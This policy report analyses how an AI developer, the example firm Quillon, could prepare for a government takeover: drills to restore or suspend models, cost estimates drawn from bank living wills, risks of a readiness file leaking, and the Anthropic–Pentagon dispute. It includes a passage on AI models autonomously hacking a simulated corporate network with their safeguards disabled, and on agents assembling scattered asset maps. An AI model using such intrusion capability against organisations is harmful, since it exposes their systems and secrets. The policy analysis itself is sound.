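Engineers would receive a set of empty computers, cut off from Quillon's live network, and the register entry for one backup. They would have to build a working service using only the backup, the items listed in its entry and the written procedures. Quillon would pass if, within 24 hours:

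- the backup's fingerprint matched the register;
- the model's answers to at least 990 of 1,000 fixed questions fell within the agreed difference from those on record;
- the safety filter blocked all 200 test requests that the live filter blocks; and
- the service had run for four hours at a tenth of critical customers' normal traffic, using invented hospital notes.

Copying the files would take little of this time. Engineers would probably spend most of it finding keys, installing the right versions of programs and discovering connections nobody had written down. For example, the restored router might keep sending requests to the identity service on the live network. It would be useful to discover this in the drill, because during a takeover it could keep the hospital waiting.

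The drill creates another full copy of the weights, so it should take place in a building as secure as the one that holds the original. Staff would add the copy to the register at the start and record its deletion at the end.

### Drill three: suspend a service safely

Officials would name one model, and Quillon would have to take it out of service without harming the people who depend on it. Engineers could practice in a test copy of the whole system several times a year. Once a year they could do it with the live service at a quiet hour, after warning customers. Quillon would pass if:

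- the model stopped answering ordinary customers within 15 minutes of the order;
- hospitals and other critical customers had moved to an earlier model within an hour, after which the suspended model answered nobody;
- Quillon's other models, logs and security monitoring kept working throughout; and
- the weights and records remained intact, and staff could restart the model within two hours of receiving permission.

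Inspectors could send a test request every ten seconds through each known route to the model. A single answer after the one-hour deadline would count as a failure. These requests could not reach a copy missing from Quillon's records, so a pass would not prove that the model had stopped everywhere.

An hour may be too long if the model itself is dangerous, so Quillon should also practice an emergency version that cuts off every customer at once. Officials would need to know beforehand how much harm that might do, and hospitals would need a way to work without the model.

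### How much a pass would prove

An unreliable procedure can easily pass a drill by luck. If Quillon's restoration procedure would fail one time in three, it would still pass a single drill 67% of the time and three in a row 30% of the time. Quillon would need 59 straight passes to show with 95% confidence that a procedure fails less than one time in 20. If it produced the information pack every week, it could reach 59 in just over a year. At four restorations a year, it would need almost 15 years, and its models and software would have changed many times by then. Infrequent drills are therefore more useful for finding faults than for measuring reliability.

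Inspectors can find more faults by making the drills harder, as the Bank of England does when it has banks consider missing staff. They could choose two of Quillon's eight key people at random and declare them unreachable. In 9 of the 28 possible pairs, nobody would be left to do one of the five tasks in the staff inventory. Seven of those pairs include D, the only person who can renew the certificates. If D taught C to renew them, only three pairs would leave a task uncovered.

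Quillon's staff would want to pass the test, but they might refuse to help in a contested takeover. A team from the receiving authority should therefore carry out at least one restoration, using the emergency credentials and the written procedures. Quillon's engineers would wait in another room and answer only written questions. Every question would reveal something missing from the records, and the authority would learn whether its own people could do the job.

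## What readiness would cost

Engineers who spend a day restoring a model for inspectors are not improving it that day. A readiness duty would impose four kinds of cost:

- compliance: the staff, software and outside reviewers who keep the records and check them;
- restructuring: moving assets between companies and renegotiating contracts, mostly once;
- slower daily work, because tighter access makes researchers wait for permission; and
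- a higher price of capital, if investors want a larger return for the risk of a takeover.

Regulators publish estimates of banks' compliance costs, and two economists have estimated how living wills affected the cost of capital. Good figures for the costs of restructuring and slower work are much harder to find.

### What American regulators think a plan costs

For its 2024 rule on insured banks, the FDIC estimated how many hours each filing takes. It valued an hour at $118.14, which combines the pay and benefits of analysts, managers and lawyers. The last column shows the hours multiplied by this rate.

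| Filing | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Updated plan, average for the nine insured banks in the eight largest groups | 89,216 | $10.5 million |
| Updated plan, average for other banks with at least $100 billion in assets | 18,101 | $2.1 million |
| First plan from a bank with at least $100 billion | 16,000 | $1.9 million |
| First shorter filing from a bank with $50–100 billion | 7,200 | $0.9 million |
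| Supplement in a year without a full filing | 3,920 | $0.5 million |

The FDIC estimated that an updated plan from one of the largest banks would take about 45 people a year to prepare. It assumed 72 or 73 hours for every billion dollars of assets, based on its experience with earlier plans rather than on measured working time. The estimate is therefore twice as high for a bank with twice the assets, even if that bank has a simpler structure.

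Together, the filings take about 590,000 hours a year and cost about $70 million. The FDIC attributed $46 million a year, or about 0.010% of the covered banks' expenses other than interest, to the changes it made in 2024.

These are a regulator's figures, and some commenters on the draft rule thought them too low. One pointed out that they left out the lawyers, accountants and risk specialists whom banks hire from outside. Another found the estimated hours reasonable and expected the rule to cost much less than bank failures do. The FDIC kept its approach because it had no better data. It also left out the cost of changing banks' internal systems, which it could not estimate but believed to be small. For an AI developer with no register or service catalogue, building those systems could be most of the first-year cost.

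The FDIC's current chairman, Hill, wants to drop requirements whose benefits do not justify the burden. The agency's June 2026 proposal would exempt 16 of the 48 covered banks and halve the paperwork for each submission, according to Cleary Gottlieb. The FDIC estimates the savings at about $68 million, averaged over 12 years.

### The British changes of March 2026

Britain has also reduced the burden. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's policy statement *PS10/26* (2026), the threshold for formal resolvability reports rose from £50 billion to £100 billion in retail deposits on April 1. Small domestic banks now have to review their recovery plans, which describe how they would save themselves before needing resolution, every two years instead of every year. Simpler reporting on loss-absorbing debt will follow in January 2027, according to Credit Connect's *Bank of England streamlines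 reporting and disclosure requirements* (2026).

In its July 2025 consultation paper, the Bank of England estimated that the higher threshold would save the industry between £1.2 million and £1.8 million a year. Less frequent reviews would save each small bank between £105,000 and £155,000 a year, or £7 million to £10.5 million in total. The law did not require a full cost-benefit analysis, because the changes added no costs. The savings from less frequent reviews may be smaller than estimated, since the PRA expects banks to use the extra time to write better plans.

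The higher threshold saves little because it releases none of the banks that already report. It exempts only a few growing banks that would have crossed the old threshold. Those banks avoid the formal report and the public summary but still have to prepare for resolution, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of becoming resolvable. UK Finance (2025), the industry's trade association, welcomed the higher threshold in its response but gave no cost figure of its own.

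### Living wills and the price of capital

Living wills may have cost banks far more by raising the return their investors demand. *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (Cetorelli and Traina, 2018), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, estimated that the requirement to write living wills raised banks' annual cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, about a tenth of their funding costs. A bank with $1 trillion of funding would pay $2.2 billion more each year.

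A bank's cost of capital is an average of what it pays for each kind of funding, weighted by how much of each it uses:

cost of capital = (E × cost of equity + D × cost of deposits + B × cost of other debt) ÷ (E + D + B)

Here E is shareholders' equity, D is deposits and B is other debt. Interest payments show what deposits and debt cost. Shareholders receive no fixed interest, so Cetorelli and Traina calculated the return that would reconcile each bank's share price with analysts' forecasts of its profits.

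Their sample covered 159 listed American banks from 2009 to 2016, of which 23 had to write living wills. Those 23 were much larger than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Instead, they built a "synthetic control" for each of the 23, a weighted mix of the other banks chosen so that its cost of capital followed a similar path to the real bank's before the duty began. If the real bank's cost then rose above that of the mix, they attributed the gap to living wills. They also ran the calculation on banks without the duty to see how often chance produced a gap as large. The duty started in July 2012 for the largest banks and in 2013 for the rest of the 23, which makes it less likely that a single event explains the result.

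Cetorelli and Traina interpret the increase as a lost subsidy. Investors who expect the government to rescue a bank accept a lower return, because taxpayers carry part of the risk. A believable plan for letting the bank fail makes a rescue less likely, so investors demand a higher return. The results fit this account. The cost of equity rose by about 80 basis points, while the cost of deposits, which were already insured, did not measurably change. The increase was also larger at banks whose failure would have done more damage to the financial system.

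Multiplying each bank's increase by its assets gives a total of about $42 billion a year, including $14 billion at Citigroup. If the interpretation is right, shareholders lost a benefit that taxpayers had been providing, so this was not a loss to the economy as a whole.

The estimate is less secure than the interpretation. The average bank with a living will had more than four times the market value of its synthetic control, so the method did not fully control for size. The largest banks also faced new stress tests and stricter capital and liquidity rules in the same years, and the staggered start dates only partly separate the effect of living wills from that of these other measures. Cetorelli (2018), a blog post about the study, links the increases directly to each bank's likelihood of a bailout, but the study's measures of systemic risk explain only about a fifth of the differences between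 banks.

### Why AI investors would be pricing a different risk

The 22 basis points cannot be applied directly to AI developers. A few investors may expect the government to rescue a large developer, but a readiness duty would mostly make investors worry that the government might take a profitable company and pay less than it is worth. They would want a higher return for that risk, and taxpayers would save nothing to offset the increase.

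A rough formula for the extra return is:

extra annual return = yearly chance of a takeover × share of value that investors would lose

Suppose investors think there is a 1% chance each year that the government will take over Quillon, and that they would lose half their money if it did. They would want an extra 0.5% return a year to make up for that risk. If readiness made a takeover easier and raised the chance to 1.5%, they would want an extra 0.75%. On a company worth $500 billion, that additional 0.25% is $1.25 billion a year.

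But if the law that imposed the duty also guaranteed compensation, and investors then expected to lose only 30%, they would want 1.5% × 30%, or 0.45%, which is less than they wanted before Quillon prepared. An orderly takeover might also preserve more of the business than a chaotic one. The US Constitution already requires just compensation when the government takes private property, but Quillon and the government could argue for years about the amount, or about whether temporary control counts as a taking. A clear formula for compensation, like the banks' "no creditor worse off" rule, might therefore limit the cost of readiness more than any saving on paperwork would.

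All these probabilities are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. Once several developers' shares trade publicly, economists could at least see how prices move when a legislature advances a takeover or shutdown bill.

### An estimate for one developer

The table estimates what Quillon would spend each year on records, drills and checks, and what it would lose in research time. It assumes that a compliance employee costs $400,000 a year and that a researcher or engineer costs $1 million a year including shares, or $4,000 per working day. Outside reviewers also charge $4,000 a day, and reading a petabyte of stored data costs $1,000. Quillon has 1,000 researchers who work with weights or training systems. These prices and the quantities in the table are illustrative assumptions, and only the quantities differ between the two cases.

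| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who maintain the records | 10 people: $4 million | 50 people: $20 million |
| Software for the register and service catalogue | 3 engineers: $3 million | 12 engineers: $12 million |
| Monthly storage scans | 5 petabytes of likely weight files: $0.06 million | 500 petabytes, everything Quillon stores: $6 million |
| Drills | 6 a year, each with 15 engineers for two days and $80,000 of computing: $1.2 million | 24 a year, each with 40 engineers for three days and $270,000 of computing: $18 million |
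| Outside assurance | 250 days: $1 million | 2,500 days: $10 million |
| Research time lost to tighter access | 0.5%, or 12 minutes a week each: $5 million | 5%, or two hours a week each: $50 million |
| **Total** | **$14.3 million** | **$116 million** |

Lost research time is the largest item in both cases, at 35% of the low total and 43% of the high one. It is also the hardest to predict, because it depends on how well engineers design the access system. Researchers may barely notice a system that approves routine requests automatically, but they could lose more than the estimated two hours a week if they have to wait for a manager in another time zone.

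The low total is 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of nearly $47 billion in May 2026, and the high total is 0.25%. A developer of that size could afford either.

The table values research time at what researchers earn, which probably understates the loss. If tighter access slows researchers down, expensive computers may also sit idle. Anthropic's reported contract with xAI alone costs $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. If delays wasted 1% of that computing power, the loss would be $150 million a year, more than the total cost in the high case. Other computing jobs could use some of the idle time, so the waste might be much smaller. A developer should measure it before and after tightening access.

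Restructuring could cost more. Quillon's newest model belongs to its British subsidiary, and moving it to the American parent might count as a sale. If the tax authorities valued the model at $10 billion and Quillon could deduct nothing, Britain's 25% corporation tax would come to $2.5 billion, over 20 times the high annual total. Giving the parent a contractual right to use the model in a takeover might avoid most of this tax. Suppliers may also want payment for promising to keep their contracts in force. A 0.1% price increase on leases as large as the $417 billion in Anthropic's filing would add $417 million over their life.

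A duty limited to records and drills would therefore be cheap for a large developer, but one that forced Quillon to move its assets, or that frightened its investors, could cost billions.

### Costs that security rules already impose

A developer would have to pay for some of these measures anyway. It needs access controls and searches for stray copies to protect its weights from thieves, and a developer that follows the EU's code of practice may already keep a registry of where it stores its weights. If Quillon already had the software, ran the scans and accepted the lost research time for those reasons, readiness would add only the cost of the staff, the drills and the outside assurance. That would be $6.2 million in the low case and $48 million in the high case, less than half of each total.

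The overlap is probably incomplete, because officials need plainer and fuller entries than a security team does. But some of the extra work would benefit Quillon even without a takeover. A second person who can renew the certificates can cover when the first is ill, and a restoration drill also prepares engineers for an ordinary data center failure.

Legislators estimating the cost of a readiness law should start from what developers already do. They would overstate the cost if they included security measures that developers already have in place, and understate it if they assumed that every developer had carried out its security commitments.

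### Who should pay

Banks mostly pay for their own resolution planning, but the FDIC has proposed a discount on deposit insurance that would reward them for some of it. Sullivan & Cromwell report that if every large bank earned the full discount, it and a general cut of the same size would together reduce premiums by about $3.4 billion a year. The discount would account for roughly $1.7 billion of that, about 24 times what the FDIC estimates all the filings under its 2024 rule cost each year. The comparison is loose because the discount rewards different work, but it shows how much in premiums the agency might give up for information it could use quickly.

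AI developers have no common insurance fund that could offer such a discount. A government could instead pay a fixed sum for each drill a developer passed, or count readiness in a developer's favour when awarding contracts. Contracts would be a weak incentive for a company that does not want the government as a customer.

The case for making developers pay is that they profit from services whose sudden end could harm others. If they did pay, they would pass some of the cost on to customers through higher prices. But a takeover is more the government's choice than a bank failure is, and officials who pay nothing have little reason to limit what they ask for. If the government reimbursed every expense, developers would have little reason to keep costs down.

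Developers could reasonably pay for the records and access controls that good security already requires. The government would pay for what it alone needs, such as training its own operators, storing sealed copies of the records and running extra drills. Developers could fund the outside reviewers through a fee, as long as the authority chose the reviewers, since a reviewer who depends on the developer for next year's contract may be reluctant to report a failure. The compensation formula would still matter more to investors, because it would determine who bears the loss in an actual takeover.

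### Smaller developers and where to draw the line

Some costs are no lower for smaller companies. The FDIC's estimates suggest this is true of banks. A bank with $100 billion in assets needs an estimated 16,000 hours for its first plan, or 160 hours per billion dollars, compared with 73 hours per billion for later updates. The first plan takes longer because a newcomer has to design its records before it can maintain them.

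Suppose a small developer has 30 researchers and $50 million in annual revenue. It hires two compliance staff ($800,000), assigns half an engineer's time to the register ($500,000), holds two short drills ($60,000), buys 50 days of outside review ($200,000) and loses 0.5% of its research time ($150,000). At the prices in Quillon's estimate, the total is about $1.7 million, or 3.4% of revenue. That is over 100 times the share that a developer with Anthropic's revenue would spend in Quillon's low case.

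Exempting every small developer would solve this problem, but a small company could still train a dangerous model. Under the British system, banks below the £100 billion threshold that would still need a full resolution must prepare for it in proportion to their size, but they do not publish reports. As a similar compromise, a small AI developer could keep a weights register and a tested way to stop its models, without a full service catalogue or frequent drills.

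The choice of measure for a threshold matters as much as the number. The PRA considered total assets and lending but kept retail deposits, because deposits indicate how much a firm's failure would disrupt customers. For an AI developer, the duties to keep services running could apply once enough hospitals, public offices or infrastructure operators depended on its models. The duties to secure and stop models could depend on tests of the models' capabilities, including tests before release. Revenue is easier to check than either, but the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $500 million in revenue would exclude a developer with a dangerous model and few customers.

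A threshold based on the cost of training would need regular revision. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving about every eight months, and computing prices stayed the same, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $35 million in a year and $12.5 million in two. UK Finance wants regulators to index bank thresholds to economic growth, which would normally raise them, but raising a training-cost threshold would exempt more of the models it was meant to cover.

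Adding a separate threshold for readiness would also make the rules harder to follow. UK Finance cites an estimate that British financial firms faced more than 53 regulatory thresholds in 2020. The thresholds for resolution reports, stress tests and the leverage rule were once all £50 billion. By October 2025 the leverage threshold was £70 billion, the stress-test threshold was equivalent to about £105 billion of lending, and the PRA had proposed £100 billion for resolution reports. UK Finance argues that this confuses investors, because a bank can now count as systemically important under one rule but not another. The PRA prefers to stagger the thresholds somewhat, because a bank that faced several new duties at once might decide not to grow.

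The PRA also considers each bank's circumstances before setting the date of its first report. An AI authority could do the same for most duties, giving a developer that has just crossed the threshold perhaps a year to build a service catalogue. It should allow much less time for the weights register and the emergency controls, since a thief could steal a new model on the day its training ends.

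## What readiness would reveal, and to whom

The records that help officials take over a developer would also help others rob, outbid or pressure it. Different teams at the developer already hold much of this information, but gathering it into one readiness file would save a thief as much time as it would save officials in an emergency.

### Who would want which part

| Reader | Most useful items | What the reader could do with them |
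|---|---|---|
| Thieves and foreign states | Locations of the weights, with the custodian and key holder for each copy | Pick the worst-protected copy and the person to bribe or hack |
| Rival developers | Unreleased models, running training jobs and names of key staff | Time their own launches, guess at a research direction and hire the people who matter most |
| Investors | Dependencies, especially contracts that a supplier could end | Revalue the shares, or trade on an unreleased model before other shareholders know about it |
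| Employees | The list of key people, and any record of who would help an authority | Ask for more pay, or find out which colleagues have agreed to cooperate |
| The public | Critical customers, drill results and the rules for opening the file | Judge whether a hospital's service would survive a takeover, and whether officials have too much power |
| The government | All of the above, particularly suppliers and unreleased models | Run, secure or stop the systems in an emergency, or put pressure on the company at other times |

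Information becomes more dangerous when it is combined. For the backup of Quillon's newest model, the landlord of the British data center knows the address, the custodian's job may be on a public profile, and colleagues know that the American security team holds the key. A thief needs all three facts, and the register puts them in one entry. Storing the key holders' names separately would therefore protect Quillon more than removing half the entries.

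Items also differ in how long they stay useful. After a theft, Quillon could replace its passwords within days and move its most important copies, but it could not replace its key people, whose names would be useful to a spy for years.

### What the public sees of a living will

The public section of an American bank's plan is an executive summary that covers:

- the bank's important companies, main businesses and foreign operations;
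- its senior officers and its main regulators;
- basic figures for assets, liabilities, capital and funding;
- its derivatives business, and the payment and settlement systems it belongs to;
- its main information systems, and how it manages resolution planning; and
- its resolution strategy, in outline.

The confidential section has the details an official would need, such as cash forecasts for each company and obstacles to a sale, so outsiders cannot check whether the strategy would work. They can still compare it with what happens later, as critics did with the optimistic plan Silicon Valley Bank filed a few months before it failed.

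In its public section, a developer could similarly name its companies, describe its types of critical customers, report which drills it had passed, and explain who may open the confidential part and when. If a drill revealed a weakness in a safety filter, the developer would need to fix the weakness before publishing the result.

The law protecting the confidential part would need some adjustment. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records, has a specific exemption for bank supervision. AI developers would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, unless a readiness law gave them their own.

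### Sensitive files that federal agencies failed to protect

An exemption from disclosure does not stop a thief, and intruders have reached comparable files at three federal agencies.

In January 2024, an intruder broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Chemical plants had used it to report their dangerous substances, weak points and security plans. It also held personal details of people the government had checked for links to terrorism. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken anything, but told the plants that the intruder might have seen their files. The agency had encrypted the data and said the intruder's type of access did not extend to the encryption keys.

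The law behind the chemical program had expired in July 2023, about six months before the break-in. CISA could no longer require the plants to send this information but still had what they had already sent. A readiness law should therefore set a deadline for an agency to delete its files if the program ends.

Even a well-guarded readiness file could leak if officials emailed extracts to one another. In 2025, the OCC, which supervises national banks, disclosed that intruders had read the email of some of its executives and staff, including highly sensitive information about the condition of banks. According to press reports, the breach involved about 150,000 emails going back to 2023, and some large banks then limited what they sent the agency electronically. A leak of readiness information would also give developers a reason to send less.

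The US Office of Personnel Management suffered the largest of the three breaches. In 2015 it disclosed that intruders had stolen background check records on 21.5 million people, including the fingerprints of 5.6 million. The forms described people's debts, relatives, foreign contacts and, in some cases, mental health. American officials blamed China. The records resemble a developer's staff inventory because a foreign state could learn from them who had access to secrets and how it might put pressure on those people.

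These cases do not show how often files leak from agencies, and files could leak from a developer too. But a second copy adds to the risk. If each holder had a 2% chance of a breach every year, the chance of a file leaking within ten years would be 18% with one holder and 33% with two. An agency that held the files of five developers would also attract more determined thieves than any one of those developers would.

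### The falling cost of a break-in

AI is making some cyberattacks much easier. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

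GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, a twentieth of the budget RAND assigns to its weakest attacker.

Someone using the public version against a guarded company would have a harder time than the models did in the test. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Still, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organizations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

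Attacks that take little effort strengthen the case for keeping a readiness file on a disconnected drive in a safe, even if officials would need an extra hour to fetch it. They also weaken one argument against creating the file. An intruder could have a capable AI agent search thousands of scattered documents and assemble the asset map, so leaving the records scattered would offer less protection than it did when a thief had to find and read them all.

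### If officials use or publish a trade secret

A developer could also lose its secrets to officials who open the file for an unexpected purpose. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it takes one.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to sell pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law promised to protect any data a company had marked as a trade secret. The Supreme Court held that if the agency disclosed data from those years, or used it to assess a competitor's product, it could owe Monsanto money. In 1978 Congress changed the law to allow certain uses and disclosures. Monsanto could not object to those uses of data it submitted after the change, because it had known the terms.

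The wording of a readiness law would therefore affect what a developer could claim. If the law promised that officials would open the file only during a takeover, but they then opened it to gain an advantage in contract talks, the developer would have a good case. If the law reserved the right to use the file for any national security purpose, the case would be much weaker. But the developer might reply that Monsanto received a valuable permit in exchange for its data, whereas a readiness duty would offer nothing in return. The Supreme Court accepted a similar distinction in a 2015 case about raisin growers.

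Compensation can't make a published technique secret again, and the *Monsanto* rule does not cover theft by an outsider. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without permission commit a crime, but that law does little for a company whose secret is already out.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best recent evidence of how American officials treat a developer that refuses them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out most of the facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans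 on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

Both restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them through technology or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that using the Act would have implied Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label implied it was a threat.

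Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

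Hegseth relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memo suggesting that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model after the Pentagon had deployed it. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered a milder measure.

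In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that the judge gave too little weight to the military's need for certainty. On this view, a company may decline the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1.

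Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion, in which the majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who manipulates a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic does not need remote access to do this, because it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the military will need new versions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority was also concerned that restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as covering only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

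On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

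The government's policy has been inconsistent. In April, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying it. In June, the government issued the export-control directive against two of the company's models. Michael has since said the government could use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

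### Would a map make a takeover likelier?

The confusion a takeover would cause gives a developer some protection. An official who expects weeks of chaos, and perhaps a model nobody can run, has a good reason not to attempt a takeover. A complete readiness file would weaken that reason, and it could also make threats more effective even if no takeover followed. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic would have been more frightening if the Pentagon had known how to run the company's systems without its staff.

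Officials could abuse the list of dependencies even without a takeover. Hegseth's order targeted Anthropic's business partners, and Judge Lin called it a secondary boycott. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's computing suppliers, also sell services to the military. A service catalogue would show officials which suppliers a developer most needs.

Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have objected to broad government power over AI companies in general. Londono (2026) argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk. Frazier (2026) criticizes the June directive in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* as singling out one company's models. The Cato Institute (2026) also warned that once the government starts taking stakes in private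 companies, the only argument left is over who uses that power and for what. Cato joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supported Anthropic in the San Francisco case.

Adam Thierer, a technology policy scholar, makes a more economic argument in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls full ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalization, and opposes both. He argues that competition between companies reveals which ideas work, and that innovation would suffer if officials had to pick the companies and technical approaches. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. The R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* includes his warning that the 5% stake would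 encourage companies to court politicians rather than customers.

Thierer's argument counts more against owning or directing AI companies than against keeping records about them, because a register of weights does not require officials to choose between technologies. Londoño's argument applies more directly, since a readiness file would add to a power that already has few limits. If Londoño is right, legislators should decide the limits on that power before they require the file.

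The case for a map is that a frightened government may act anyway, and without one it will act more slowly, more broadly and with more mistakes. The Anthropic dispute offers some support. The Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" on March 2, three days after the president ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" because checking how each contractor used Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. If the Pentagon had already listed those uses, such a broad exclusion would have been harder to justify on those grounds.

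But officials who want to hurt a company will not use a map to limit the damage. Judge Lin found that Hegseth and the president wanted to make an example of Anthropic, which suggests that they wanted the ban to be broad. The government's lawyers later described its scope much more narrowly in response to a lawsuit, and they did not need a map to do so. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports their assurance that military contractors could still use Claude for other work.

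A map could also protect a developer from false accusations. An independently checked list of credentials might have settled in February whether Anthropic could switch off a deployed model. The government would then have had to drop its claim sooner, though the D.C. Circuit's ruling shows it could have won on other grounds.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. A map is worth having if it prevents more harm in real emergencies than it causes through abuse. The two are equal when:

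extra yearly chance of abuse = (yearly chance of an emergency takeover × harm the map prevents) ÷ harm from an abusive takeover

Suppose the chance of an emergency takeover is 1% a year, and an asset map would reduce the harm from one from $40 billion to $20 billion. The map would then prevent an average of $200 million of harm a year. If an abusive takeover would do $100 billion of harm, the map is worthwhile only if it raises the yearly chance of one by less than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody knows the real figures, and some of the damage from abuse, such as frightening other companies into silence, is hard to measure in dollars. People who trust their government will think the map adds very little to the chance of abuse, but Anthropic's lawyers would probably disagree.

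Making the map has some benefits even if the developer never shares it. For example, Quillon should want to know about its stray copies and one-person tasks. Legislators could therefore require developers to make the map and decide separately who may see it.

### Who should hold the file

No known rule prescribes how AI developers should store a readiness file. The table compares four options, scored from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The scores are judgments that assume a contested takeover.

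| Who holds the file | Speed in a takeover | Protection from theft | Protection from abuse | Protection from a developer that falsifies or withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, with regular inspections | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| The authority | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Both: the authority has an outline, and the developer keeps names and locations | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| An outside custodian, who keeps it sealed until a court or two agencies agree to open it | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

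If the developer keeps the file, thieves have no extra target and officials cannot browse it. A cooperative developer could hand it over in minutes, but one fighting the takeover could delay for weeks or deliver an altered version.

If the authority keeps the file, it can act at once on the day of the takeover. The developer could not withhold the file then, although it could have submitted false entries months before. The authority also becomes responsible for protecting several developers' secrets, and its staff could consult those secrets during an unrelated dispute.

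With a split file, the authority might hold only an outline. It might know that Quillon has 60 copies in Britain and two people who can restart a training run, but not where the copies are or who the people are. Stealing the outline would do limited harm, and officials could use it to press Quillon to fix weaknesses in advance. In a takeover, though, they would still depend on Quillon for the names and locations.

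Sealing the file gives the most balanced scores. The custodian would store an encrypted copy, and several people could hold pieces of the key. The main weakness is that nobody normally reads a sealed file, so false or outdated entries could survive for years. Inspectors could reduce this problem by checking a sample of the entries at the developer's offices, then watching staff seal the same version.

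Requiring two agencies to agree before opening the seal offers little protection if both answer to the same president. Judge Lin found that eight agencies besides the Pentagon had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, most of them within hours of the president's post. A second agency would probably have approved a request to open Anthropic's file just as quickly.

A court is more independent but could be slow. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case. But judges can approve search warrants within hours because they hear only from the government at first. A readiness law could use a similar procedure, then give the developer a hearing within a few days. This check would also be imperfect, because judges can be reluctant to question the military during a conflict, as the D.C. Circuit's April order shows.

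The law could limit the damage from a mistaken approval by dividing the file into three sealed parts, for stopping, securing and operating the systems. The part for stopping a model would list its running copies and the cloud accounts billed for them. Officials who had proved only that a model was dangerous would get that part, but not the names of the researchers or the contracts that suppliers could cancel. The custodian would record each time a part was opened and tell the developer at once, so officials could not read the file in secret.

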